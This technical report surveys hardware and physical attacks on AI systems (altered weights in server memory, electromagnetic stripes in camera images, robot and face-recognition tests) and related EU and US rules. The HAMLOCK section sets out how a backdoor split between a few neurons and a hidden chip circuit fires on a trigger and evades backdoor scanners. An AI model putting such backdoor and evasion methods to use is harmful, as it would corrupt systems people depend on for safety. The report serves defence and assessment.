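*Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, which Garland (2026) wrote for Eclypsium, notes that Nvidia cooperated in the demonstration. A spokesperson told CNN that the scenarios were hypothetical and already known to the industry, and that strong memory-access protections can block the attack. An IOMMU, which limits the memory a device can reach, is one such protection. A TEE should also help, because it keeps outside devices away from protected memory.

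Eclypsium agrees that defences exist but says they depend on how the owner configures them. The company sells security products for this kind of hardware, so it has a commercial interest in raising alarm. However, two outside experts who reviewed the findings for CNN considered them credible. One of them, Joe FitzPatrick, said the attacks were fundamentally the same as other direct memory access attacks. The target is new, because changing a few numbers in memory can now alter medical advice.

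Lyakhov, a researcher at Eclypsium, has shown how to bypass secure boot on an Nvidia BlueField 3 DPU and then attack the server's memory from it. Nvidia presents its BlueField DPUs as a separate place for security software, where an attacker who has taken over the server cannot tamper with it. That may be true of attacks from the server's side, but a compromised DPU can reach into the server, so the customer needs attestation from the DPU and the BMC as well as from the processor and GPU. Regularly hashing the weights in memory would reveal an alteration sooner, provided that the attacker cannot alter the hashing program.

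### HAMLOCK, a backdoor in two halves

All these checks assume that the chip itself can be trusted. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that breaks this assumption by splitting a backdoor between an almost normal model and a chip with a hidden circuit, so that neither half does anything wrong without the other.

The attacker changes the weights of one to three neurons, the small units that make up a network's layers, so that they produce unusually high values when a picture contains a trigger, a square of 3 by 3 pixels. The trigger barely affects the rest of the model, which still classifies the picture correctly. On the altered chip, one hidden circuit monitors those neurons. When their values are high, a second circuit adds a large number to the score of the attacker's chosen class, giving it the highest score.

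The researchers tested image classifiers on handwritten digits, traffic signs and two collections of everyday objects. With the altered chip, the version that uses one neuron put every triggered picture in the chosen class. The version with three neurons, which is harder to find by inspecting the model, succeeded in 93% to 100% of cases. Without the chip, at most 0.6% of triggered pictures ended up in that class. Accuracy on normal pictures fell by no more than 2.8 percentage points.

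Two programs that search models for backdoors, Neural Cleanse and MNTD, detected none of the altered models. Neural Cleanse looks for a small pattern that makes a model give a wrong answer, and the altered models have no such pattern. Both programs also missed an ordinary backdoor used for comparison, so the result is weak evidence that the altered models are unusually hard to detect.

Two newer methods, which examine individual pictures while the model processes them, caught 81% to 100% of the pictures that triggered the ordinary backdoor but did no better than guessing against HAMLOCK. Retraining the model did not remove HAMLOCK's backdoor. The one-neuron version still worked every time, and the three-neuron version worked at least 89% of the time.

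The claim that the circuit is undetectable has weaker support. Amgain and colleagues used chip-design software to estimate that it added at most about 0.1% to the chip's area. It added up to 3.4% to the power use of one small design and almost nothing to the others. They argue that normal variation between chips would hide such differences, but they did not try any hardware detection methods. They know of no widespread attacks of this kind on AI chips in use, though they cite hidden access circuits that researchers found in a military-grade FPGA.

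The attack targets custom chips for cars, phones and small devices. The hidden circuit can stay inactive until two triggers occur at once. It can also count calculations and activate only after a delivery robot has worked for months, so the failure would look like wear.

Swarup Bhunia, one of the researchers, told Help Net Security that watching neurons should also work for language models on custom chips (*A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*). The group is still working on this and has published results only for image classifiers.

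### Back to the factory

Attestation cannot expose HAMLOCK, because it measures software and the hidden circuit is hardware. A company might train its own model, send it to a chip supplier and later request a hash of the weights from the finished chip. But a supplier who can add circuits can also choose which hash the chip reports. The supplier may also have installed the signing key, in which case the signature proves only that the chip came from the supplier.

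A company can test the finished chip by running the same pictures on a second processor from another maker, outside the supplier's control. When a picture contains the trigger, the altered model gives the wrong answer on the altered chip but the right one on an unaltered processor. Comparing the answers should therefore reveal the backdoor as soon as somebody uses the trigger. Bhunia recommends a related method, in which software monitors the model's internal behaviour for anything unusual while it runs.

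Bhunia also recommends inspecting the manufactured silicon. If an attacker altered 1% of a large shipment, a random sample of 300 chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip, since 1 − 0.99^300 is about 0.95. If the attacker changed the design itself, every chip would contain the circuit, so inspecting one would be enough. The inspector would still have to recognise the circuit, which would fit in a square about a hundredth of a millimetre across at the size Amgain and colleagues estimate. The inspector would also need a trustworthy copy of the original design to compare the chip with.

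## Physical interference compared with adversarial examples

A model may give wrong answers when its input is disturbed, even if neither the model nor its chip has been altered. Most research on such failures is about adversarial examples. Writing the attacks as mathematical problems makes it easier to see which of the results also apply to physical interference.

### The standard problem and three physical versions

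Someone looking for an adversarial example has to solve this problem:

maximise L(f_w(x + δ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

- x is the input, such as a picture, and y is the correct answer.
- f_w is the model with weights w.
- L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse.
- δ is the attacker's change to the input, and ‖δ‖ is its size, often measured as the largest change to any one pixel value.
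- ε is the largest size allowed.

*Out of Sight, Out of Track* (Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets ε, the maximum change to each pixel, to 8 brightness levels out of 255, so a pixel value of 120 could become anything from 112 to 128.

In signal injection, the attacker can't choose δ directly. The attacker chooses a waveform a, and the device determines how the picture changes:

maximise L(f_w(S(x, a)), y), with a in A

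S covers everything that happens to the signal inside the device, including the coupling that T describes. It differs between camera models. A is the set of waveforms the attacker's equipment can deliver.

A memory attack leaves the picture alone and changes the weights to w′:

maximise L(f_w′(x), y), where w′ differs from w in at most k bits

A model with 7 billion 8-bit weights has about 3 × 10³¹ different sets of three bits, far too many to try one by one. In practice, the attacker has fewer options because Rowhammer can flip only certain bits.

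In a processor fault, the picture and the weights are both correct, but a value inside the calculation changes. Suppose the model first calculates intermediate values z from the picture and then applies a function g to get the answer:

maximise L(g(z + η), y), where η is a change that the fault can cause

Here η may affect only one number but make it enormous.

### Methods that carry over

In all four problems the attacker looks for the most harmful change available, so tests with random disturbances are a poor measure of security. In the bit-flip experiments on robot models, for example, three chosen flips did far more damage than 300 random ones.

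The usual method of searching for adversarial examples also applies to physical interference. The attacker calculates how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel (the gradient), changes every pixel slightly in the harmful direction and repeats. Researchers also use gradients to find harmful bit flips in memory. With interference, an attacker who doesn't know S cannot calculate how a waveform affects the loss. Bouzidi and colleagues therefore replaced S with a simulation of coloured stripes, written so that a computer can calculate its gradients. They varied the position and width of up to 20 stripes, which gives at most 40 numbers to search, compared with about 6 million in a full-HD colour picture.

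Defences against either kind of attack also need to be tested against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and searches again for an attack that works with it in place. The black-pixel alarm has not yet been tested this way.

### Assumptions that fail

Researchers limit δ mainly so that the changed picture still looks normal to a person. Physical interference isn't bound by that limit. In the earlier example of a purple band across a lawn, the green value fell by 70 levels, from 120 to 50, which is almost nine times the 8-level limit. A model that withstands every change within the limit could still fail on that picture.

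Interference often affects whole rows of an image, and an attacker may be unable to use it to alter one chosen pixel. A model that performs well on images striped by interference may therefore still make errors when individual pixels are changed slightly.

An adversarial example usually leaves enough of the image intact for a person to see what it shows, so a better model could in principle classify it correctly. Interference can destroy the information needed to do that. If a camera produces the same white image for a street with a pedestrian and an empty street, even a perfectly trained model cannot tell them apart from that image.

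A robustness result applies to a particular set of weights running on a processor that calculates correctly. Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs, produces better weights, but a memory attack changes them afterwards. A processor fault can also bypass what the model has learned.

### Simulated stripes on street scenes and everyday pictures

In *Modeling Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Camera-based Smart Systems*, Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) simulated the purple bands that appear when a camera's receiving chip discards rows. Their program deletes rows from a raw picture and fills in the colours as a camera would. They put 1 to 20 stripes at random positions in public test pictures and tested 15 models, three for each of five tasks. The table gives the least and most affected model for each task, with scores before and during the attack. Tasks use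 different measures, so scores are comparable only within a row of the table.

| Task | Least affected | Most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures | Inception v3, 0.68 to 0.57 | ResNet50, 0.71 to 0.49 |
| Recognising faces | AdaFace, 0.87 to 0.81 | FaceNet, 0.45 to 0.35 |
| Estimating distance | Depth Anything, 0.94 to 0.94 | BTS, 0.93 to 0.91 |
| Detecting objects | YOLOv8, 0.70 to 0.57 | DETR, 0.63 to 0.31 |
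| Outlining objects | RTMDet, 0.60 to 0.54 | Mask R-CNN, 0.53 to 0.25 |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that scores fall most for detecting and outlining objects because the model has to find an object's exact position as well as its category. But some of the loss may come from the test method, which used software to convert ordinary photographs back to raw form. This conversion typically lowered scores by 5% to 20%.

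*Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* (Liao, Yan and colleagues) applied similar stripes to 10,000 pictures taken from cars and tested three driving models that detect vehicles and mark the area where a car can drive. One of them, HybridNets, had a detection score of 0.755 in clear weather without an attack. The score fell to 0.647 with 1 to 6 stripes, 0.439 with 7 to 12 and 0.250 with 13 to 20. Its score for the drivable area fell much less, from 0.908 to 0.790.

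Small errors in marking the drivable area can still be dangerous. In some pictures, the stripes made a model mark the oncoming lane as drivable. With the most stripes, vehicle detection fell by 71% on motorways and 59% on city streets, perhaps because models trained on cluttered streets rely on finer details. The detection test covered only vehicles, so it doesn't measure how often the models would miss a pedestrian.

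Liao and colleagues also tested whether spatial pyramid pooling, a component that earlier studies had found robust to adversarial examples, protects against interference. YOLOP, which contains this component, lost about 64% of its detection score with the most stripes, while the other two models lost about 61% and 65%. YOLOP did slightly better than the others at marking the drivable area. The component gave no clear protection in detection, though results from one model are not conclusive.

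### Faces under real interference

In *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) used real interference on an unmodified phone. They showed the faces of 50 people on a laptop screen and filmed each for eight seconds, with and without a transmitting loop within 3 cm of the phone. The interference added faint vertical bars to the picture. The table shows how often seven face-recognition programs failed to match two pictures of the same person. The researchers set each program to accept two different people as the same person 0.1% of the time.

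| Program | Missed matches, no attack | Missed matches, attack |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-Face | 5.2% | 7.6% |
| SFace | 6.1% | 8.1% |
| GhostFaceNet | 6.0% | 8.4% |
| buffalo_l | 0% | 0% |
| antelopev2 | 0% | 0% |
| VeriLook | 0% | 22% |
| DINOv3 | 0.7% | 100% |

The paper's headline figure of 100% comes only from DINOv3, a general image model trained on unlabelled pictures. The commercial program, VeriLook, failed on every frame for 11 of the 50 people and on no frames for the other 39. For the first three programs, the increase of 2 to 2.4 percentage points is small compared with the variation between people, which had a standard deviation of about 20 points.

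Fitzsimmons and Czajka count the attack as a success for a person if that person's error rate rises at all. By this measure it succeeded for 56% to 58% of people with those three programs. Random variation alone could produce a figure near 50%, so this is weak evidence of an effect.

The paper also reports how often an attacked face matched someone else. For VGG-Face, this reached 96% at a looser setting with a 5% false match rate. But each face was compared with 49 others, so if the comparisons were independent, an unattacked face would match at least one of them about 92% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴⁹ ≈ 0.92).

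Fitzsimmons and Czajka recommend choosing a model trained with ArcFace, a method that pushes the representations of different people further apart. The two programs that made no errors were trained this way, but so was GhostFaceNet, which did no better than VGG-Face. GhostFaceNet is a far smaller model, so size could explain the difference in errors just as well as the training method. The test also compared frames from the same clip with each other. A real phone compares a new picture with one stored earlier, probably taken without interference, so it might make more errors.

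### When one bad frame has lasting effects

Some video models carry information from frame to frame, so one disturbed frame can affect later outputs. Bouzidi and colleagues studied trackers that follow people through a crowd by storing each person's appearance and movement, and searched for changes that would break the link between a person's current and stored states.

The table shows results for street videos with about 21 people per frame. The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines how well a tracker finds people with how well it keeps their identities apart. The pixel attack changed one frame by at most 8 levels per pixel, and the simulated stripes lasted three frames.

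| Tracker | No attack | Simulated stripes | Pixel changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOTR | 58.6 | 42.8 | 45.9 |
| MOTRv2 | 60.0 | 53.5 | 46.8 |
| MeMOTR | 67.4 | 58.8 | 41.6 |
| Samba | 62.9 | 56.4 | 48.0 |
| CO-MOT | 58.2 | 51.9 | 41.7 |

For four of the five trackers, stripes did less harm than pixel changes, although the stripes lasted longer. This makes sense because an attacker who can set every pixel has far more freedom than one who can only place stripes. In one video, a single frame with altered pixels made MeMOTR lose everyone, and it took 15 frames to start tracking people again. At 30 frames per second, a delivery robot with such a tracker could lose a pedestrian for half a second after a one-frame attack.

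Stripes at random positions might do nearly as much damage as the worst stripes found by a search, which would make the attack easier. On a sample of videos, MOTR's score fell from 52.0 to 43.4 after five steps of the search, and another 145 steps lowered it only to 41.9.

An attacker who does need the search must have the tracker's weights. The search also takes about three seconds per frame on a good graphics card, far too long for live video. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest preparing the attack in advance on a similar tracker. Pixel changes made on one tracker did transfer to others, but they were usually much less effective unless the two trackers had similar designs.

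The tests also covered three simple filters, which slightly changed the colours, blurred the picture or added noise. Against an attack that fills a tracker's memory with false people, adding noise raised MeMOTR's score from 41.4 to 63.4. Against the attack that breaks links between frames, the filters raised MOTR's score by at most half a point. The attacks in these tests changed pixels, and a filter that removes faint noise would probably do little about a broad purple band.

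### Robots that act on false pictures

In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested four models that turn pictures and spoken instructions into the movements of a robot arm. They simulated six attacks on cameras and two on microphones, using lasers, projected light, sound and electromagnetic interference. One of the two electromagnetic attacks adds purple stripes to the picture. The other, truncation, removes part of the picture and moves the rest up, as can happen when interference corrupts the addresses where a device stores each frame.

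In simulation, 12 stripes reduced the success rate of one model, OpenVLA, from 77% to 43%, averaged over four sets of tasks. The success rates of the other three models fell by at most 3 percentage points. Truncation that removed a fifth of the rows had a larger effect, reducing OpenVLA's success rate to 4% and that of OpenVLA-OFT, a later version, from 97% to 75%.

Lu and colleagues think the other models did better because they use several cameras, and OpenVLA-OFT also uses the robot's joint positions. They add that two of these models, π0 and π0-fast, may have memorised how scenes, instructions and movements go together. Memorisation could help a robot arm finish a familiar task when its camera images are poor, but it would not help a delivery robot notice a pedestrian who has just stepped into its path.

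### Training on interference

Adversarial training in its strict form solves a problem within a problem. For each picture it finds the most harmful attack on the current model, and then it adjusts the weights to reduce the loss under that attack:

minimise over w the average of [ maximum over a in A of L(f_w(S(x, a)), y) ]

Zhang et al. and Lu et al. skipped the inner search and trained on randomly chosen interference. This takes less computation, but it doesn't show how well the trained models would hold up against someone who searches for their remaining weaknesses, as Bouzidi et al. did with trackers.

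Zhang and colleagues trained three object detectors on 700 pictures and tested them on 300 others. For comparison, they trained the same detectors on 700 pictures without stripes. In the table, a detection counts as correct if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes is at least half the total area they cover.

| Detector | Normal pictures, before training | Striped pictures, before training | Striped pictures, after normal training | Striped pictures, after striped training |
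|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| YOLOX | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

DETR regained 0.11 of the 0.26 it had lost. Faster R-CNN gained only 0.05, and training on normal pictures also produced 0.03 of that gain. On a stricter measure, YOLOX kept 91% of its original score under attack after the training, compared with about 79% before it. The abstract describes this as a recovery of up to 91% of performance, but that figure includes the share that was never lost.

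Lu and colleagues trained their robot models on data, 30% of which contained one of the six camera attacks. The table shows average success rates in simulation before and after this training.

| Model | No attack | Stripes | Truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% to 73.7% | 42.6% to 61.6% | 4.2% to 15.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% to 96.4% | 95.7% to 96.4% | 74.6% to 93.2% |
| π0 | 94.2% to 91.8% | 91.7% to 92.3% | 83.8% to 91.2% |
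| π0-fast | 85.5% to 85.8% | 83.6% to 84.1% | 80.8% to 82.3% |

The loss in clean accuracy (performance without an attack) ranged from zero for π0-fast to about 3 percentage points for OpenVLA. The loss was larger on some tasks, and π0 lost nearly 8 points on the longest ones. Zhang and colleagues do not report how their trained detectors performed on normal images.

Training raised OpenVLA's success rate under stripes by 19 points but lowered it by 2.85 points without an attack. Even that small loss can matter, because most devices are rarely attacked. If every failure were equally bad, training would reduce total failures only if stripes affected more than about 13% of tasks. A maker might still accept the loss if failures under attack were much more dangerous. The decision is much easier for a model such as OpenVLA-OFT, which gained almost 19 points under truncation and lost less than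 one otherwise.

### Interference that the model has never seen

Neither training study tested a model on a kind of interference it had not been trained on. Lu and colleagues say training makes models robust to "out-of-distribution" disturbances, meaning pictures unlike those in the normal training data, but they trained and tested on the same six attacks. Even on those attacks, OpenVLA's success rate rose from almost zero to 44% under blur caused by ultrasound, but only from 42% to 45% under projected light.

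Real interference takes several forms, so training a model on purple bands may not prepare it for the vertical bars in the phone experiment, the coloured bands described in *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, or a false object drawn into a CCD camera's picture.

Research on printed patches gives some reason to hope that training on one kind of interference helps with others. *IPG* (2025) reports that training an object detector on adversarial patches also made it better at handling patches of random noise. Both kinds of patch cover part of an object, so a detector can learn to rely on what remains visible. Stripes across the whole picture leave less to rely on. A simple, direct test with Lu and colleagues' set-up would be to train on five of the six attacks, test on the sixth, and repeat for each attack.

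### How well simulations match hardware

Training a model on interference requires thousands of attacked pictures, which are slow to produce with real equipment, so Zhang and colleagues compared simulated stripes with real ones. They photographed 100 pictures on a monitor while interfering with the camera's cable, then simulated the same stripes. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between the real and simulated raw pictures was about 0.9, as high as between two normal pictures of the same scene. After the software filled in the colours, the similarity was 0.80, compared with 0.87 for two normal pictures, because real interference also leaves coloured specks.

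This is good evidence that the program correctly reproduces the effect of losing given rows. It does not show that the program can predict which rows an attacker would remove, because the researchers used the real pictures to work out which rows were missing. When they deleted random rows instead, the similarity of the raw pictures fell to 0.5, no higher than the similarity between an attacked and a normal picture.

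Zhang et al. and Liao et al. also tested whether real and simulated stripes lowered detection scores equally. Neither found a statistically significant difference, and Zhang et al. call the effects indistinguishable. But each test pooled about a dozen models with widely differing scores, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. Both also used the same set of real attack pictures, so neither result independently confirms the other.

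Lu and colleagues also trained the four models to put a block in place with a real robot arm and interfered with its cameras. The results for interference were worse than in the simulation and do not support the "strong alignment" they describe between the two. π0-fast succeeded in all ten attempts without an attack but failed all ten with real stripes, although it had kept almost its full success rate in the simulation, even at the strongest setting. Under real truncation, all four models failed every time.

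Ten attempts is a small sample, but if the true success rate were above 26%, ten failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. The real models had learned from only one hour of demonstrations, which may have made them more fragile than the simulated ones. The simulation greatly underestimated the danger. Lu and colleagues tested their trained models only in that simulation. Bouzidi and colleagues based their simulated stripes on effects measured in real cameras, but they acknowledge that they have not tested the attack on hardware.

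### Robust models or trustworthy signals first

Supporters of robust models consider them a necessary last layer of defence because every earlier layer, from shields to alarms, lets some interference through. A robust model also works without detecting an attack, and it adds no delay. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, warn that a safety measure that takes too long can make even a correct decision useless to a robot. The best evidence for robust models is that two face-recognition programs made no errors under real interference on a phone with no added protection. Training has also made models more robust, but this has been shown only in simulations.

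The opposing view is that engineers must secure the signal before relying on the model. The truncation results support this view, since OpenVLA failed all of the longest tasks even after training on truncation. The results from the real robot arm also support it. The argument about the white picture is stronger, because it holds for every possible model. Attacks on weights and processors are another reason to secure the hardware first, since they damage the model that is supposed to be robust. However, checking only the digital data is not enough, because it misses interference that enters before the sensor's converter.

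A device can also check its signals against measurements of its own position or movement. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) compares the camera picture with a robot arm's measured joint positions, which could expose a false second arm in the picture. The researchers also tested it against adaptive attackers, though they mainly studied printed patches. A delivery robot could similarly compare the movement in its pictures with the turning of its wheels, provided the interference does not also disturb the wheel sensors.

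The evidence favours securing the signal first, at least for devices that strangers can approach, because an alarm can stop a robot when the picture no longer contains enough information. The model then has to withstand only the interference that the alarm misses. If D(a) is the alarm's reading for waveform a and θ is its threshold, the attacker's problem becomes

maximise L(f_w(S(x, a)), y), with a in A and D(a) ≤ θ

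The maker can test the whole system by checking whether an attacker can still hide a pedestrian without setting off the alarm. If so, the maker has to lower the alarm threshold θ and accept more false alarms, or train the model on the interference that got through.

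## Tests and legal duties

Manufacturers already test their products against ordinary interference, and European laws that take effect between 2026 and 2028 also cover some deliberate attacks. Neither the tests nor the laws were designed mainly for AI models.

### What an immunity test does

An immunity test checks whether a device keeps working in a known electromagnetic field. Technicians put the running device in a shielded room and aim an antenna at it. They set the field to a fixed strength, raise the frequency in small steps and watch for malfunctions. Then they turn the device and repeat the sweep. Other tests inject interference into cables or imitate lightning surges and static sparks.

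For radio waves, most civil products follow IEC 61000-4-3, part of a series from the International Electrotechnical Commission. Each frequency is at most 1% above the last, and the field stays on for at least half a second. A sweep from 80 MHz to 6 GHz takes

ln(6,000/80) / ln(1.01) ≈ 434 steps

so it can finish in under four minutes for each side of the device and antenna position.

Other industries use similar tests with different field strengths and pass criteria.

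| Test | Products | Field strength | To pass, the device must |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61000-4-3 | civil electronics | usually 1 to 30 volts per metre, depending on the product | meet the criterion in its product standard, usually normal operation throughout |
| ISO 11452-2 | car components | agreed between carmaker and supplier, often up to 100 | keep each function within an agreed performance class |
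| IEC 60601-1-2 | medical equipment | 3 in hospitals, 10 in homes, up to 28 for nearby radios | remain safe and keep its essential functions |
| MIL-STD-461G, method RS103 | American military equipment | up to 200, depending on where it is installed | show no malfunction beyond its specified tolerances |

These figures come from editions published between 2014 and 2020, and a maker should check them against the edition in force. Power rises with the square of field strength, so a field of 200 volts per metre carries about 4,400 times the power of a field of 3 volts per metre. The pass criterion matters as much as the level, because a device that is allowed to lose a minor function briefly can pass in a field where it would fail a stricter criterion.

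### What the tests miss

The civil levels represent ordinary surroundings, not somebody holding a transmitter beside the device. In open space, a transmitter of P watts produces a field of roughly

E = √(30 × P × G) / d

volts per metre at a distance of d metres, where G describes how strongly the antenna concentrates its power. With 10 watts and an antenna that doesn't concentrate it (G = 1), the field is 10 volts per metre at 1.7 metres. Anyone closer exceeds the level that many products have to withstand. The formula becomes unreliable very near the antenna, where many published attacks took place.

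The test signal also follows a fixed pattern. In IEC 61000-4-3, its strength rises and falls 1,000 times a second, whatever the device is doing. The researchers who injected false images into CCD cameras timed their signal to each frame and row, which a standard sweep does not do. At 1 GHz, the test frequencies can also be 10 MHz apart, so an attacker might find a narrow weak spot between two of them.

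A redesign can shrink a product's safety margin. Jiang and colleagues point out that low-power designs use lower voltages, which leave less room between a valid signal and noise. A maker who fits a more efficient processor should therefore repeat the test even if the casing and cables stay the same.

The most important weakness in tests of AI systems is the pass criterion. A technician may check that the camera delivers a picture, the computer responds and the wheels turn, but all of these can work while the model fails to detect a pedestrian. Intel's Neural Compute Stick, for example, kept returning answers after an electromagnetic pulse had made almost all of them wrong.

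A laboratory could detect such failures by showing the robot scenes with known answers during the sweep. It would have to stay at each frequency for longer than half a second, because that gives only 15 frames at 30 frames per second. If interference hid a pedestrian in 10% of frames, and the frames were independent, the laboratory would have a 21% chance of seeing no failure (0.9^15). Staying for ten seconds would almost certainly reveal the problem, but each sweep would then take 72 minutes. The laboratory could save time by staying longer only at frequencies where the picture or the camera's black pixels change.

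### Article 15 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk AI systems, which include AI that protects people's safety in certain products and AI used for sensitive purposes such as remote biometric identification. *Article 15*, on robustness and cybersecurity, requires these systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the systems or their surroundings. They must also resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities.

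Article 15 doesn't mention electromagnetic interference or tampering, but its general wording on faults and unauthorised third parties can cover both. For example, a passing tram that puts stripes in a camera's picture causes a fault, and somebody who produces the same stripes with a transmitter is an unauthorised third party.

The list of attacks specific to AI fits physical attacks less well. It includes poisoned training data, poisoned components used in training, attacks on confidentiality, flaws in the model, and inputs designed to make a model make a mistake. A striped picture might count as such an input. A weight that Rowhammer changes after training is neither an input nor training material, so it is covered mainly by the general wording.

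*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identified legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness without giving a number, and leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Until those exist, a maker can't tell how much accuracy a model may lose under interference and still comply, whether 3 percentage points or 20.

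These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 because standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to AI used for the listed sensitive purposes, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

A company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A biometric system first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay on the market for years without complying with Article 15. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

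Under the Omnibus, Article 15 also no longer applies directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The digital rights group EDRi objects in *AI Omnibus deal* that harms from AI do not fit neatly into product safety law. That is a reasonable concern about AI in general, but the machinery law is already more explicit than Article 15 about physical interference.

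### The Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, applies from 20 January 2027. Several of its safety requirements could cover attacks on AI-guided machines.

| Section | Requirement | Attacks it could cover |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5.11 | "external radiation does not interfere with its operation" | false signals in sensors and wires |
| 1.2.1 | control systems withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to danger | any attack the maker could have foreseen |
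| 1.1.9 | safety-critical software and data are "adequately protected against accidental or intentional corruption" | altered weights and bit flips |
| 1.1.9 | the machine collects evidence of interventions in its software and in certain hardware | altered programs and some replaced parts |
| 1.2.6 | "fluctuation in whatever manner of the power supply" does not lead to danger | voltage glitches and interference through power cables |

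Section 1.5.11 sets no limit on the strength of the radiation, but the regulation's general principles restrict its requirements to conditions the maker foresees and to foreseeable abnormal situations. If the state of the art makes a requirement impossible to meet, the maker has to come as close as possible. So a delivery robot would probably not have to withstand a military microwave weapon.

It is harder to decide whether a hand-held transmitter is "reasonably foreseeable". Researchers have published dozens of such attacks, so a maker would struggle to argue that nobody could have expected one. But most worked only at short range or in a laboratory. Courts have not yet had to interpret the requirement.

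The duty to collect evidence has gaps too. For hardware, it covers components that transmit signals or data and are relevant to accessing safety-critical software. A network port clearly qualifies, but the cable between a camera and its processor might not. A transmitter outside the casing may leave no evidence.

Some safety requirements give attackers new opportunities. The Machinery Regulation requires automated machinery to have a connector for diagnostic equipment, which an intruder may also try to use. Connecting another device must not create a danger, so the maker has to secure the connector.

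Where remote supervision is relevant, an autonomous mobile machine must also be unable to operate when the supervisory function is inactive. An attacker who jams the radio link could therefore stop a compliant robot. The supervisor offers only limited protection against a false camera picture, because the supervisor's information comes from the machine. If interference removes a pedestrian from the picture, the supervisor may miss the pedestrian as the model does.

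### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (European Union, 2024) covers products with digital elements, such as connected devices and their software. Its main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Where applicable, based on a risk assessment, products must protect stored and transmitted data, commands and programs "against any manipulation or modification not authorised by the user", report corruption, and keep their essential functions available, even after an incident.

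Weights are stored data and a camera's pixel values are transmitted data, so this wording can cover bit flips and interference on a data line. It fits less well when a false voltage enters before the converter, because the data is then wrong from the start.

A product must also have no "known exploitable vulnerabilities" when it goes on sale. This could affect a maker who buys a lidar or camera model that researchers have already disrupted. The maker might argue that the product's casing or second sensor prevents the attack, but would need a test of the finished product to support this.

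The Cyber Resilience Act lists tamper-resistant processors and microcontrollers among its "important" products, which face stricter assessment, but it does not require robots to contain them. A chip maker who advertises tamper resistance may therefore face more scrutiny than a robot maker who uses an ordinary chip.

Some AI devices fall under other laws. Springlex's *Article 2 Scope* (2024) reproduces the exclusions for medical devices and for motor vehicles covered by the EU's vehicle safety regulation.

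Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, including those in products already on sale. An owner may mistake an interference attack for an ordinary crash, and the maker would then never learn of it.

### Medical devices and vehicles

In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has set cybersecurity requirements for connected medical devices since March 2023. The Food and Drug Administration's cybersecurity guidance recommends restricting access to test ports and putting tamper-evident seals on casings and sensitive connectors. These are recommendations, so a maker can propose other ways to meet the law.

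The agency covers interference in separate guidance on electromagnetic compatibility (EMC), issued in 2022, which refers makers to standards such as IEC 60601-1-2. EMC tests and security assessments could both miss a false heartbeat like the one researchers injected into a heart monitor in 2013, because a standard immunity test doesn't imitate a heartbeat and a security assessment may concentrate on software and networks.

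UNECE, the United Nations body that coordinates vehicle rules, also covers interference and cybersecurity in separate regulations. UN Regulation No. 10 tests whether vehicles withstand interference, at about 30 volts per metre over most of the frequency range. UN Regulation No. 155 requires carmakers to manage cybersecurity risks, and the EU has applied it to all new cars since July 2024. Its list of threats includes manipulating the information a sensor collects, for instance with a magnet near a gearbox sensor. It therefore addresses sensor tampering more directly than anything in Article 15, but it mainly concerns how a carmaker assesses and manages risks, and it does not set a field strength or a maximum number of missed pedestrians.

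### Standards for safety, security and AI

Functional-safety standards are meant to keep a machine safe when its electronics fail. Engineers estimate how often parts will fail by chance and add safeguards until the risk is low enough. These estimates don't apply to deliberate attacks.

Recent standards link safety, security and AI more closely, but each covers only part of the problem. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, for industrial robots, added cybersecurity where it affects safety. ISO/PAS 8800, published for road vehicles in December 2024, addresses random hardware errors in AI components as well as the model's errors. Neither is a test of how a model performs while someone deliberately interferes with its sensors.

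European makers are also waiting for harmonised standards. A maker who follows one can presume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reported in August that such standards for AI in machinery were not yet available. In the meantime, makers may use harmonised standards written for the AI Act once those exist.

The Cyber Resilience Act also leaves makers little time between the publication of standards and the legal deadlines. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, the first standards were due in the third quarter of 2026 and more in October 2027, less than two months before the law applies in full. In July 2026 the Commission proposed delaying the 2026 deadlines for these standards by two months, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes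 the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back*. The legal deadlines stayed the same, so makers would have less time to redesign and test their products.

### A delivery robot sold in the EU

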